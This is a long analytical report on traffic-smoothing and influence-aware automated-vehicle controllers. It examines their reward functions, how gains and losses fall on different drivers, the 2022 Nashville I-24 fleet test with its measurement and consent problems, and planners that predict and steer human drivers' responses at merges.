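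At the bottleneck, everyone benefited. In the stop-and-go wave, drivers saved a lot of fuel but drove slightly slower. The controller saved the most fuel in free-flowing traffic, where it slowed everyone from 72 mph to about 50. The number of vehicles getting through hardly changed, because slower cars follow one another more closely, so a road authority that tracked only that number would have missed the slowdown.

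The formula has no term for travel time, which probably explains much of this result. To address this, the team switched to a different controller above 60 mph that leaves free-flowing traffic almost unchanged. Like the learned controllers, the hand-designed candidates slowed free-flowing traffic, in their case by 12% to 15%.

The team thus accepted one trade of time for fuel and rejected another, and their figures imply a rate for each. In the wave, a driver lost about two seconds per mile, or five and a half minutes for each gallon saved. In free flow, the loss was at least 19 seconds per mile, or more than 46 minutes per gallon. With fuel at $3 a gallon, the first trade is a bad deal for anyone who values their time at more than about $33 an hour, and the second for anyone who values it at more than about $4 an hour. A developer could state openly how many minutes of drivers' time it would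 trade for a gallon of fuel, and an approver should ask for that figure.

The team caught the free-flow problem because it checked speed and throughput when choosing among controllers, although the reward function included neither. The reward function and the tests a developer uses to choose a controller therefore both help define the benefit, and an approver needs to see both.

### Weighing one driver against another

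The Nashville formula treats the fuel of every driver in the line alike. Other researchers adjust how much another driver's outcome counts against the controlled car's own. They borrow a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person divides benefits between themselves and someone else. Wang (2024), in *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving*, writes it as an angle φ:

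score = cos(φ) × (the car's own outcome) + sin(φ) × (the outcome for the driver behind)

At 0 degrees, which psychologists call egoistic, only the car's own outcome counts. At 45 degrees (prosocial), both outcomes count equally, and at 90 degrees (altruistic), only the other driver's outcome counts. Between 0 and 90 degrees, one unit of the other driver's outcome is worth tan(φ) units of the car's own, or 0.58 units at 30 degrees. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses the full circle. Above 270 degrees, the sine is negative, so another driver's loss raises the score. These angles describe competitive drivers who block others.

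The angle can help software predict what people will do. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), a study of highway merging and left turns across traffic, estimating each human driver's angle reduced prediction errors by 25%. When the angle is used to control a car, however, a designer picks it. *Learn2Drive* (2025), for example, describes a neural network that computes the acceleration with the highest weighted score.

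Wang simulated a controlled car with three human drivers behind it on a road with two red lights. The car was scored on how gently it accelerated, and the followers on how close they drove to a desired speed of 30 m/s (67 mph). Moving from the egoistic to the altruistic setting made the car's score 7% worse and the followers 5% to 6% faster, with the nearest driver gaining most. The prosocial setting made the car's score 5% worse and the followers less than half a percent faster.

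The effect looks much larger in the half minute when the cars were slowing for a red light, with the altruistic setting raising the followers' speed by 46% to 87%. But reaching a red light sooner is of little use to drivers who then have to wait, so the result for the whole drive is a better measure of the benefit.

An angle of 45 degrees also doesn't guarantee a fair balance, because it weights the two terms equally even when one is much larger than the other. In Wang's formula, a follower traveling at 10 m/s instead of 30 adds ½ × 20² = 200 every second, while a controlled car accelerating at 1 m/s² adds only ½. Partly because the terms differ so much in size, Wang used an angle of about 6 degrees rather than zero for the egoistic car. Until a designer puts the two outcomes on a common scale, the angle is a poor guide to whose interests prevail.

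Deciding what the other driver wants is harder. In *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, Ozkan and Ma (2021) also assume that the follower wants to drive at the speed limit. In their simulation, changing the automated car from egoistic to prosocial cut the follower's average distance from 32 to 15 meters and the time gap from 2.2 to 1.1 seconds. They count this as better traffic flow and suggest that the driver may come to trust the car more, but someone concerned about rear-end collisions would count it as a loss.

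Controllers described as helping the driver behind can therefore push that driver in opposite directions. The Nashville formula favors a slower, steadier follower who saves fuel, while the other two favor a faster one who saves time. Wang acknowledges that the follower's outcome could be defined differently, for example as matching the speed of the car ahead as smoothly as possible.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises a related objection: one driver generally cannot see another's goal, so concern for others can realistically cover only things like their safety and comfort. It also objects that the single angle does not distinguish selfish drivers, who value their own outcomes highly, from reckless drivers, who value nobody's. Both points are reasons to base a formula on outcomes that nearly everyone wants, starting with avoiding collisions.

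An altruistic setting can still have drawbacks. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* (2023), altruistic cars in moderate and heavy traffic did better than egoistic ones on safety but worse on mobility and fairness, at the same overall level of courtesy.

### One action judged by three rules

Suppose a controlled car is approaching an on-ramp with 24 drivers behind it. If it holds its speed instead of slowing to make room, it and the 24 drivers each save one second, but two drivers trying to merge lose 10 seconds each. Should it hold its speed?

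| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's time | 25 × 1 − 2 × 10 = +5 seconds | Hold speed |
| Social value orientation at 45°, where the other party is the driver behind | 0.71 × (1 + 1) ≈ +1.4 | Hold speed |
| Social value orientation at 45°, where the other party is the two merging drivers | 0.71 × (1 − 20) ≈ −13 | Make room |
| Nobody may be worse off | Two people lose 10 seconds | Make room |

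With social value orientation, whose interests the car weighs against its own matters more than the angle, which sets how much weight those interests get. The car holds its speed at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees if it considers the driver behind, but makes room at any angle above about 3 degrees if it considers the merging drivers. Wang's formula includes only the driver behind, so a car using it could be fully altruistic and still not let anyone merge from the ramp.

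The simple sum has the advantage of counting all 27 people, but the gain disappears if each driver in the line saves 0.8 seconds rather than one, a difference that a highway test could hardly measure. The sum also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. Over 250 workdays, each driver in the line would gain about 4 minutes and each merging driver would lose about 42. If people took turns in these positions, everyone would come out slightly ahead, but someone who lives near the ramp merges there every morning and would lose time each day.

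On the other hand, traffic management constantly delays some people to help others, and a rule against making anyone worse off would forbid most of it, including traffic lights. *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, 2020) describes a system that relaxes first-come, first-served order at an intersection and swaps cars when this helps traffic overall. It uses social value orientation to keep the swaps socially acceptable. A rule against making anyone worse off would forbid any swap that delayed a car by even a second.

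The rule also needs a baseline. The controlled car delays each merging driver by 10 seconds compared with a courteous driver, but not compared with the many human drivers who would not have made room at the ramp either. A developer who claims that nobody is worse off should therefore have to say which traffic they are comparing against.

Even where everyone can gain, the rule doesn't settle how to divide the gains. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) treats automated and human-driven cars as two groups bargaining over the width of the road. Suppose one group needs 40% of the road to go as fast as it would in fully mixed traffic, and the other needs 50%. The remaining 10% could go to either group or be split between them without making anyone worse off. The paper notes that improvements for traffic as a whole often leave the automated cars themselves worse off.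 In its simulations, however, cars that pursued only their own speed could still end up sharing the road in a way that benefited both groups.

People may be more willing to give something up than the strict rule implies. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample in Germany how automated vehicles should drive in everyday situations. Participants were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But accepting a risk in a survey is different from being delayed by a stranger's car, so this is weak support for imposing burdens that nobody agreed to.

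A workable compromise is to add up the gains and losses but limit how much any one person or group may lose. With a limit of five seconds, the car in the example would have to make room, but it could still hold its speed where merging drivers lose only a second or two. The limit is still a judgment about other people, but the people on the ramp can understand and dispute it.

### Who is left out of the sum

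An assessment of benefits is most likely to overlook people who were left out of the simulator. The Nashville team trained its controller on a single simulated lane, with no ramps, adjacent lanes or side streets, so the software could not learn to avoid delaying drivers in those places.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller with and without lane changes. On the recording with the most severe waves, controlling 4% of cars raised fuel economy by 20% without lane changes and by 15% with them. The 15% gain came with a 5% drop in the number of vehicles getting through. They also found that allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually let fewer vehicles through.

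If 2,000 cars an hour want to use a lane that could just carry them all, a 5% drop in flow leaves 100 of them still waiting after an hour. These cars may be far behind the controlled car and its 24 followers, so the formula leaves out their lost time and the fuel they burn while waiting. If the queue reaches a ramp, it can back up onto local streets and delay people who were not going to use the highway. The *Ego2Flow* benchmark already counts such waiting vehicles, so developers can't justify ignoring them on technical grounds.

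Drivers in the next lane can gain by moving into the gap ahead of the automated vehicle, even though this weakens its smoothing of traffic. In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, throughput was highest when human drivers filled the gaps. A formula that counts every cut-in as a failure would leave out that benefit.

Ramps are harder because the people using them have the fewest options. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of highway where an on-ramp is followed closely by an off-ramp. Drivers entering and exiting have to cross paths there, so the model treats their movements as fixed. The only vehicles with a choice are those continuing along the highway in the lane nearest the ramps, which can stay in that lane or move over to avoid the conflict. The automated cars choose whichever option reduces delay for everyone, and the human drivers then do what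 is best for themselves.

In this model, adding automated cars often has no effect, because selfish human drivers adjust and cancel out the improvement. Total delay falls only when the share of automated cars passes certain thresholds. Below a threshold, more automated cars could take a slower route without helping anybody. Anyone who claims that each added car brings a little more benefit therefore needs evidence for the particular place, and near ramps the claim may be false.

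An approver can address much of this by asking for separate results for people in the controlled cars, the drivers behind them, those in the next lane, those on the ramps and those on nearby streets. The results should cover travel time and hard braking as well as fuel. An average across these groups can hide a large loss to a small one, as in the ramp example.

The people inside the controlled cars also had a say in how the cars drove, an advantage that no formula includes. During test drives in Nashville, drivers gave feedback on the ride, and in response the team kept the cruise control's set speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average. The drivers behind felt the same changes in speed, but they had no way to comment and probably did not know there was anything to comment on.

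## Testing the effect on a public highway

A simulation shows only how a controller affects simulated drivers. To see how real drivers would respond, the CIRCLES consortium sent its cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville in the week of November 14, 2022. The experiment, called the MegaVanderTest, was the largest test of traffic-smoothing cars up to that time. It is a useful model for measuring influence on drivers who don't know they are being influenced, but it also shows how hard such measurement is. The cameras recorded about three million vehicle tracks over five mornings, and the evidence still doesn't settle how much fuel the fleet saved.

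### A central planner and 100 cruise controls

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system's two layers. A central server, the speed planner, calculated target speeds along the highway and sent them to the cars over the cellular network. Software in each car then determined how to follow the target in the surrounding traffic.

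*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the planner set its target speeds. Its commercial traffic data arrived three minutes late, so a neural network used the last six minutes of data to forecast where the congestion would be three minutes later. The planner then added the speeds that the controlled cars reported every second, which revealed differences between lanes. Finally, it averaged the speeds over the road ahead so that the cars would not copy every dip in speed.

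For a moving wave, the planner then used the smoothed speed as the target. For a fixed bottleneck, such as the one near Exit 59, it added a buffer zone where the cars slowed down before they reached the queue. Smoothing a wave need not delay the drivers behind by much, but a buffer is meant to hold them back so that more vehicles can get through the bottleneck.

In most of the cars, the software adjusted only the factory cruise control. The three gap settings were roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and the set speed stayed between 20 and 73 mph. The software could detect a vehicle within about 80 meters but could not measure its distance. In a few Toyotas, the researchers had more sensor data and could command acceleration directly.

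The team could swap one controller for another without changing the rest of the system. Lee and colleagues note that this let them choose the next morning's controller using data less than 24 hours old. This is a good way to get a new system working, but it makes the results harder to interpret because the system changed during the week the team was measuring its effect.

### Routes, lanes and the share of controlled cars

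The team first planned to send all 100 cars around a single loop between Exits 66 and 57. According to Ameli and colleagues, each lap would have taken about 34 minutes, so the fleet would have added about 176 cars an hour to each traffic light where the cars turned around. At one of those lights, 355 vehicles an hour were already turning left. The researchers expected the extra cars to create a long queue and disrupt traffic.

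They therefore used two overlapping routes with different turning points. About two thirds of the drivers took a route of roughly 7.2 miles each way in lanes 2 and 3. The others took a 6.6-mile route in lane 4, on the far right. None of them used lane 1, the carpool lane. The controller was meant to work only on the westbound side, toward Nashville, where the morning congestion was.

On a 4.2-mile stretch of the highway, 276 cameras on 40 poles recorded the traffic. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which introduces the camera system, lists large tests of traffic-smoothing vehicles among the system's purposes. Without the cameras, the researchers would have known very little about the drivers they were trying to influence.

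One vehicle often appears in the recordings as several separate tracks, because bridges block the view and software has to stitch together images from different cameras. Jang and colleagues report about 600,000 tracks each morning, but the average track covers only 311 meters and lasts 18 seconds. The data are therefore much better for measuring how smoothly traffic moved than for determining whether a particular driver got to work sooner.

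Ameli and colleagues also estimated the penetration rate in advance. They expected a lap of the longer route, with one westbound pass, to take 42 minutes, so 100 cars would make about 143 westbound passes an hour. If 4,500 vehicles an hour traveled across the three lanes they used, controlled cars would make up about 3% of the traffic. Hayat and colleagues give an expected range of 1% to 3%, lower than both the 4% in the simulations and the 5% that Vanderbilt University reports.

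The difference matters because waves grow back behind each controlled car. At 3%, the top of the expected range, evenly spaced controlled cars in one lane would have 32 human drivers between them. If each vehicle took up 25 to 30 meters, the controlled cars would be 825 to 990 meters apart. The strongest smoothing measured that week faded after about 600 meters, so even at 3% the fleet was probably too sparse to keep a whole lane smooth.

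### Five mornings in November

According to the log Jang and colleagues published, the team ran a main fleet every day that week except Tuesday, and a few trial cars every day except Friday to test changes for the next morning.

| Morning | Main fleet | Trial cars | Recorded problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Nov. 14 | More than 80 cars on ordinary adaptive cruise control | 5 with the learned controller | Planner failed to publish targets or gave only default values |
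| Tuesday, Nov. 15 | None, because of bad weather | 8 with the learned controller | None |
| Wednesday, Nov. 16 | More than 80 with the learned controller | 10 | Planner offline for about 10 minutes; cars mistook some eastbound stretches for westbound |
| Thursday, Nov. 17 | More than 80 with the learned controller | 10 with a software fix | Planner's server responded slowly or not at all |
| Friday, Nov. 18 | 100 with the learned controller | None | None |

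Monday provided the best comparison. The fleet used ordinary cruise control that day, with more than 80 cars on the highway and their drivers asked to stay in one lane. Adding that many cars and asking their drivers to stay in one lane both change traffic, whatever software the cars run. Comparing a later morning with Monday would therefore show the controller's effect more clearly than comparing it with a day without the fleet. However, traffic on one Monday differs from traffic on one Wednesday or Friday for many other reasons.

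Thursday's fault came from a database query that grew until it overloaded the server. The team fixed it by storing the results for reuse, which made the query more than 100 times faster. Friday was therefore the only morning when the full fleet ran the complete two-layer system without a recorded fault.

### What the cameras recorded

The main difficulty, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can know what traffic would have done on those mornings without the fleet. They also considered the days too different to compare directly, so they sorted vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car, in 50-meter steps. If the controlled cars smooth traffic, vehicles close behind them should drive more steadily than vehicles farther back.

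In the data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, the team found that speeds varied less and vehicles used less fuel per second close behind a controlled car. Both the variation and the fuel use rose steadily with distance behind the car. The team estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

A successful controller would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Average speed also rose with distance, and measuring fuel per second favors slow driving here, as it did in the reward function. Suppose a car far behind drives at 12 m/s and burns 1.2 grams of fuel per second, while a car close behind drives at 10 m/s and burns 1 gram per second. The second car burns 17% less per second, but both burn 100 grams per kilometer. The comparison has to use fuel per kilometer to show a saving.

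Drivers also partly choose how close they stay to a controlled car. Someone who likes to accelerate hard may quickly pass a slow car with a large gap in front of it, while a calmer driver stays behind. Traffic near the controlled cars would then look smoother even if the controller had changed nobody's driving. Vehicles are also more likely to be far from any controlled car when and where few controlled cars were driving, and traffic there may have been faster anyway.

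The amount of data doesn't solve these problems. Each 50-meter step contains more than 2.5 million data points, but they all come from the same three mornings, and the planner mostly failed on one of them.

The team made a narrower comparison using only the slower traffic on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m. They measured how widely speeds and accelerations were spread and got 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 meters behind a controlled car, 29% lower than the 14.40 for those 300 to 600 meters behind. The measure is the square of an area, so the area the data typically covered was only about 16% smaller. This is better evidence than the pooled results because it compares vehicles in the same hour and largely leaves out free-flowing traffic, but calmer drivers staying closer to the controlled cars could still explain the difference.

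The comparisons between days are weaker. On Tuesday, speeds clustered around 10 m/s and 30 m/s, which Jang and colleagues take as the slow and fast parts of stop-and-go waves. The two clusters were less distinct on Friday, but Tuesday's weather was bad enough to keep the fleet off the road, and rain or poor visibility changes how people drive. Jang and colleagues also report that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but the caption to their Friday chart gives the standard deviation as higher. An approver would need to see the underlying numbers before relying on that comparison.

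### Where the savings figures come from

In March 2025, Berkeley researchers who had worked on the test reported energy savings of 15% to 20%. The article by Jang and colleagues gives no such percentage for the road test. The figure most likely reflects the trend described above, which compares estimated fuel use close behind a controlled car with fuel use farther back. If so, it has the same weaknesses and applies only to vehicles near a controlled car. If 30% of the traffic were close enough to save 20%, traffic as a whole would save 6%.

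Two other percentages are easy to mistake for results from the highway test. A U.S. Department of Energy project overview gives a goal, set before the test, of at least 10% energy savings. Jang and colleagues report a 9% gain in fuel economy from a simulation in which 4% of the vehicles were controlled.

Wang and colleagues simulated the planner at a bottleneck, also with 4% of vehicles controlled. Fuel economy rose from 45.2 to 52.1 miles per gallon, and 5% more vehicles got through. They say total fuel use fell by 34%, but their figures, 163.6 gallons without control and 137.7 with it, give a reduction of 16%. Total fuel use fell partly because the simulated vehicles covered about 3% fewer miles, and fuel use per mile fell by 13%.

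A web page about the planner, with the same main title as the article, *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, reports that traffic density on the road fell by 8% overall and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks, but it doesn't give the baseline. Lower density is also not a benefit in itself. The number of vehicles passing per hour equals density times speed, so an 8% drop could mean that the same number of vehicles moved about 9% faster, or that 8% fewer vehicles got through at the same speed.

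The claim that one automated car can influence up to 20 others comes from the ring experiment by Stern and colleagues, in which one controlled car shared a closed track with about 20 human drivers. The figure reflects the number of cars on the track, so it doesn't measure how far one car's influence can reach. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) presents the Nashville test as building on that study and quotes a project mathematician saying that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road." The Nashville results don't yet support so broad a claim.

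Later work has not established what the fleet achieved in 2022. The project's main articles appeared in a control-engineering journal in February 2025. Ji and colleagues used the same cameras for their 2026 estimate of possible emission savings, but they analyzed traffic from 2024.

### One car in one wave

The clearest road result comes from a single Toyota, which Hayat and colleagues drove in lane 3 with their hand-designed controller on Wednesday between 8:10 and 8:50 a.m. A researcher in the passenger seat monitored the software. The controller could engage only above 20 mph, so when it disengaged in slow traffic, the driver followed its commands manually until it could re-engage.

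The team selected one wave and compared the vehicles ahead of the controlled car with those behind it. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 meters ahead and 9.4 m²/s² over the 400 meters behind, or 52% lower. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical deviation from the average speed, was 31% lower, at 3.1 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s. For part of the wave, the controlled car held a steady speed while the traffic ahead stopped and started. It then caught up with the slowest section and had to slow down too.

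The size of the reduction depends heavily on which vehicles the comparison includes:

| Vehicles behind the car, up to | Compared with 1,400 m ahead | Compared with 200 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −44% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

The same car on the same morning reduced speed variance by 74% or increased it by 5%, depending on the distances used. The article's introduction says that variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometers behind the car, but its own table shows a 5% increase at that distance. A developer should therefore choose the distances before looking at the data, and an approver should ask for the whole table.

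Even so, this result is more convincing than the fleet averages. It follows an identifiable wave up to the controlled car and shows how much of it remained past the car. Human drivers tend to amplify waves, so one would not expect a large reduction by chance. Hayat and colleagues also looked at lane 1, where the wave continued through the same stretch without weakening. They chose lane 1 over the adjacent lane because the controlled car might have affected traffic next to it. But lane 1 is the carpool lane and may attract different traffic.

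The experiment also covers only one wave, and the team reports no figures from a follow-up run on Thursday. More than 80 other controlled cars were on the highway that Wednesday, so another of them may already have affected some of the surrounding vehicles. The result shows that a single car can weaken a wave on an open highway, but not how often that happens or whether anyone saved fuel or time.

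### What a sound comparison needs

The most useful improvement would be to choose at random each morning whether the fleet runs the new controller or ordinary cruise control. The same cars would follow the same routes either way, and ideally the drivers would not know which software was active. Any difference between the two sets of days that was too large to be chance would come from the controller.

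Five mornings are far too few for this. A common rule of thumb for the number of mornings needed in each group is:

mornings = 16 × (normal variation between mornings ÷ effect to detect)²

Suppose fuel use per mile normally varies by 10% from one morning to the next. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of 10%, the researchers would need 16 mornings with the controller and 16 without it. For the same chance of detecting a 5% saving, they would need 64 of each, or about six months of workdays. If they could halve the normal variation by matching mornings with the same weekday, weather and traffic volume, they would need 16 of each to detect the 5% saving.

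The Nashville team could not have done such matching in 2022, because the camera system was first used during the test. Ji and colleagues later had recordings of nine weeks of weekday mornings on the same stretch, made between May and July 2024. Researchers could use such recordings to estimate how much ordinary mornings differ, and therefore how long a future test needs to run.

A sound test must also measure traffic beyond the lane behind each controlled car. If the fleet holds traffic back before a bottleneck, the road downstream may flow better while a queue grows upstream, perhaps outside the cameras' view. The test area should therefore include the end of the queue, the ramps, and the lanes without controlled cars. Otherwise the researchers could conclude that the fleet had reduced delays when it had only moved them elsewhere.

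Safety is harder to measure because crashes are rare. Ameli and colleagues put traffic on the camera stretch at about 230 million vehicle miles a year. At an assumed rate of two crashes per million miles, that is about 460 crashes a year. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 1,500 crashes in each group, or more than three years of traffic with the fleet and as many without it. A week without a crash would provide almost no evidence about whether the system is safe.

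Near-crashes happen more often than crashes and can give an earlier warning. One common measure is time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. A driver 20 meters behind a car and approaching it at 10 m/s has two seconds left. Researchers could count how often this figure falls below a fixed limit, how often drivers brake hard, and how often someone cuts in close ahead of a controlled car. The Nashville cameras can track such events, and recorded the traffic around a crash on November 23, the week after the test.

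Ameli and colleagues listed braking frequency among the main things they wanted to measure, along with energy use and speed variation. The road results from Jang and colleagues cover energy and speed but include no count of hard braking, near-crashes or crashes. An approver should make that count a condition of any larger test, because a controller that saves fuel by opening large gaps may also lead impatient drivers to take risks around the vehicle.

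### Who agreed to take part

Volunteers drove the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues report that 702 people responded to the announcement, 308 passed the checks and 170 attended the training. The drivers learned their routes and completed a practice lap. They were told to put safety first, ahead of staying on the route, using the cruise control and keeping to their lane. Each morning, a team member asked whether they felt comfortable and had any questions. They could stop after any lap.

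The researchers wanted to change how the surrounding motorists drove, but nobody asked those motorists for their consent. More than 150,000 vehicles use this part of Interstate 24 each day, and the cameras recorded those that passed during the test. Many of the drivers would have had no practical way to avoid the experiment on their way to work.

In the United States, the main rules for such research are in a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which applies to research on human subjects that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy both participate, and both funded the Nashville project. Whether passing motorists were human subjects remains an open question.

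Under the rule, a person is a human subject if researchers obtain information about them through an intervention or interaction and then analyze it, or if researchers use private information that identifies them. An intervention can include changing a person's surroundings for research. Simply filming traffic would probably fall outside this definition, because drivers on a highway can expect others to see them and a record of a vehicle's position doesn't include the driver's name. Sending in 100 cars to change people's driving looks much more like an intervention. A human-driven car's speed is its driver's behavior, and the purpose of the test was to change that behavior, though the researchers could answer that they studied vehicles rather than people.

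Counting motorists as human subjects would not have required the researchers to get 150,000 signatures. An institutional review board, the committee that reviews such studies, can waive consent if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations;
- the researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver;
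- any use of identifiable private information is necessary in that form;
- the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare;
- people receive relevant information afterward, where appropriate.

The Nashville test could plausibly meet these conditions. Asking each driver for consent would have been impossible, and one gently driven car poses about the same risk as many others on the road. The minimal-risk condition needs the most scrutiny because a fleet repeats the same behavior hundreds of times each morning. Drivers who cut in or tailgate can also endanger people who never came near a controlled car. A board has to judge these risks before the main test produces data. Smaller trials can help it do so, and the consortium ran tests with 4 and 10 vehicles in 2021.

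Ameli and colleagues describe three years of planning, down to the flow of cars through the parking lot, but they mention neither an ethics review nor a notice to other motorists. The universities may well have held a review and left it out of an engineering article. Temple University's announcement came only after the test was finished. An approver should ask for the ethics board's written decision, including whether it considered the motorists human subjects and why it found the risk minimal.

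Advance notice may affect the results, since drivers who know about the test may look out for the controlled cars or behave differently around them. Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the Nashville experience that such projects need better communication, because cars driving at speeds chosen for the traffic as a whole can behave in ways other drivers don't expect. Road signs and local news could announce the highway and the period some weeks earlier without identifying the specific cars or mornings. US rules for emergency medical research offer a precedent. When patients cannot consent, researchers must consult the community and publicly disclose their plans before they begin.

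The Common Rule generally doesn't cover a company that pays for its own test, so a carmaker could use a software update to change how thousands of cars affect the traffic behind them without any review board having to consider the other drivers. A road authority that has a say in such a test can close this gap by requiring independent review, public notice and near-crash reporting as conditions of its approval, whoever pays for the test.

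## Planning moves that steer a particular driver

Unlike the Nashville cars, which influenced whoever was behind them, an influence-aware planner chooses its moves partly for the response they will draw from one particular driver. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presented a method that much of the later work builds on. Until then, automated cars had generally predicted where other vehicles would go and planned to stay out of their way, which made their driving timid. In heavy traffic, such a car may wait a long time to merge, while a human driver edges over and counts on somebody to make room.

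Sadigh and colleagues gave the planner a goal and a model of the driver, and it calculated the maneuvers from these rather than following programmed ones. The car pulled in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes so that a driver moved into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that a driver would cross first.

### Modeling the driver

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) sets out the method in full. The planner represents the driver by a reward function, on the assumption that people drive in a way that gets them what they want. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, closeness to the middle of the lane, speed, alignment with the road, and distance from the automated car. The last feature is a penalty that rises steeply as the two cars get close.

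To find the weights, Sadigh used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers drivers' goals from recorded driving. The technique assumes that people usually, but not always, take the action that scores highest. An action that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores three points more is about 20 times as likely. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

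The recordings came from one person in a driving simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes. In the 2016 method, the planner treats every driver it meets as if they drove like that person.

### The nested calculation

Let m be the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and h the driver's. The planner solves one problem inside another:

h*(m) = the h that maximizes D(m, h)

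m* = the m that maximizes C(m, h*(m))

D is the driver's reward and C is the car's. The inner problem is to predict how the driver would respond to a given move. The outer problem is to find the move that is best for the car, given that response. The car carries out only the first step of the best plan and then repeats the calculation, so it can change course if the driver responds differently than predicted.

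There are far too many possible moves to try them all. The software starts with one plan and keeps adjusting it, which requires knowing how much the driver's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly. Calculus gives the answer:

shift in h* per unit of m = −(∂²D/∂m∂h) ÷ (∂²D/∂h²)

Suppose the car brakes at m, the driver behind it brakes at h, and the driver's reward is D = −a × h² − b × (h − m)². The driver dislikes braking, with weight a, and dislikes braking less hard than the car ahead, with weight b. The driver maximizes this reward by braking b ÷ (a + b) times as hard as the car. With a = 1 and b = 3, the car can make the driver brake at 1.5 m/s² by braking at 2 m/s². If b is only 0.25, the driver brakes at 0.4 m/s² in response to the same braking, and if b is zero, the driver doesn't brake.

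In this example, the car influences the driver only through b, which represents the driver's wish not to hit the car ahead. In the full method, too, when the car slows or blocks someone, most of its influence comes from the collision penalty. The planner creates a situation in which carrying on would be dangerous and relies on the driver to avoid the danger.

### The assumption that the car moves first

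In reality, the driver is also trying to influence the car. A full model would have each side account for what the other expects it to do, but Sadigh rejects this approach because it takes too long to compute and because people do not solve games in their heads while driving.

The planner instead treats the encounter as a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The automated car, always the leader, commits to a move, and the driver sees it and chooses the best response. This requires the driver to predict what the car is about to do, which is plausible over a few moments, and to accept the role of follower. Sadigh acknowledges that the model would not work well in adversarial situations.

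### A merge with three possible moves

Suppose an automated car is doing 20 m/s (45 mph) in a lane that is about to end. In the next lane, a driver 15 meters back is doing 25 m/s. The car can wait and merge behind the driver, edge toward the lane line hoping the driver makes room, or pull in ahead at once. The driver can hold their speed or slow to 20 m/s. Outcomes are scored in points for convenience, with −100 for a crash.

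| Car's move | Driver's score for holding speed | Driver's score for slowing | Predicted response | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and merge behind | 0 | −5 | Hold speed | −4 |
| Edge toward the line | −3 | −5 | Hold speed | −5 |
| Pull in ahead | −100 | −5 | Slow | 0 |

Edging over makes the driver uneasy but not enough to slow down, so the car loses time and still merges behind. If the car pulls in ahead instead, the driver must slow down or crash. The planner predicts that the driver will slow down, so the car pulls in.

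A planner that predicted the driver would hold 25 m/s whatever happened would score that last move at −100 and wait. Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast with a car that merges behind a driver when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead when it predicts that the driver will brake.

The driver in the example loses five points so that the car can save four, but the car's score doesn't include the driver's loss. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes subtracting from that score the inconvenience the car causes, measured against how well off the driver could have been. If this inconvenience has a weight above 0.8, the car waits. The paper acknowledges that the right weight is hard to set. It also finds that a courtesy term helps explain recorded human driving, so a planner without one may be pushier than the people around it.

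The leader-follower assumption matters just as much, because by making the car the leader, the programmer largely decides who gives way. If the driver were the leader and had committed to holding their speed, the car's best response would be to wait, and the driver would lose nothing.

### When the driver does not respond as predicted

The merge goes well if the driver is watching. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so a driver who reacts after one second still has 10 meters and can match the car's speed by braking gently, at 1.25 m/s². A driver who looks up from a phone after 2.5 seconds has 2.5 meters left and must brake very hard, at 5 m/s². If the driver hasn't braked after three seconds, the cars collide.

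Because the car keeps replanning, it can speed up if it detects that the driver is not slowing. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it has to start within 1.75 seconds of pulling in, and it needs clear road ahead. Clear road is least likely in dense traffic, where the car has the most reason to force its way in.

The 2016 method plans around the driver's most probable response, so a small chance of inattention does not affect its choice. Sadigh says this should be fixed. But averaging over the possible responses helps only if the crash penalty is large enough. Suppose a crash scores −100, 2% of drivers fail to respond, and every failure ends in a crash. Pulling in then scores −2 on average, which is better than −4 for waiting, so the planner would pull in and cause a crash in one merge out of 50. With a crash at −1,000,000, it would pull in only if fewer than four drivers in a million failed to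 respond. The crash penalty therefore sets the highest crash rate at which the planner will still pull in, and an approver should ask what the penalty is.

Drivers who are watching may have other priorities. Someone late for work may speed up to close the gap before the car crosses the line, expecting it to back off. Someone who doubts that the car will pull in may hold their speed. With the scores above, holding is the better choice for a driver who thinks the chance of the car pulling in is below 5%. In both cases, the driver and the software each act as the leader, and the driver does the opposite of what the software predicted.

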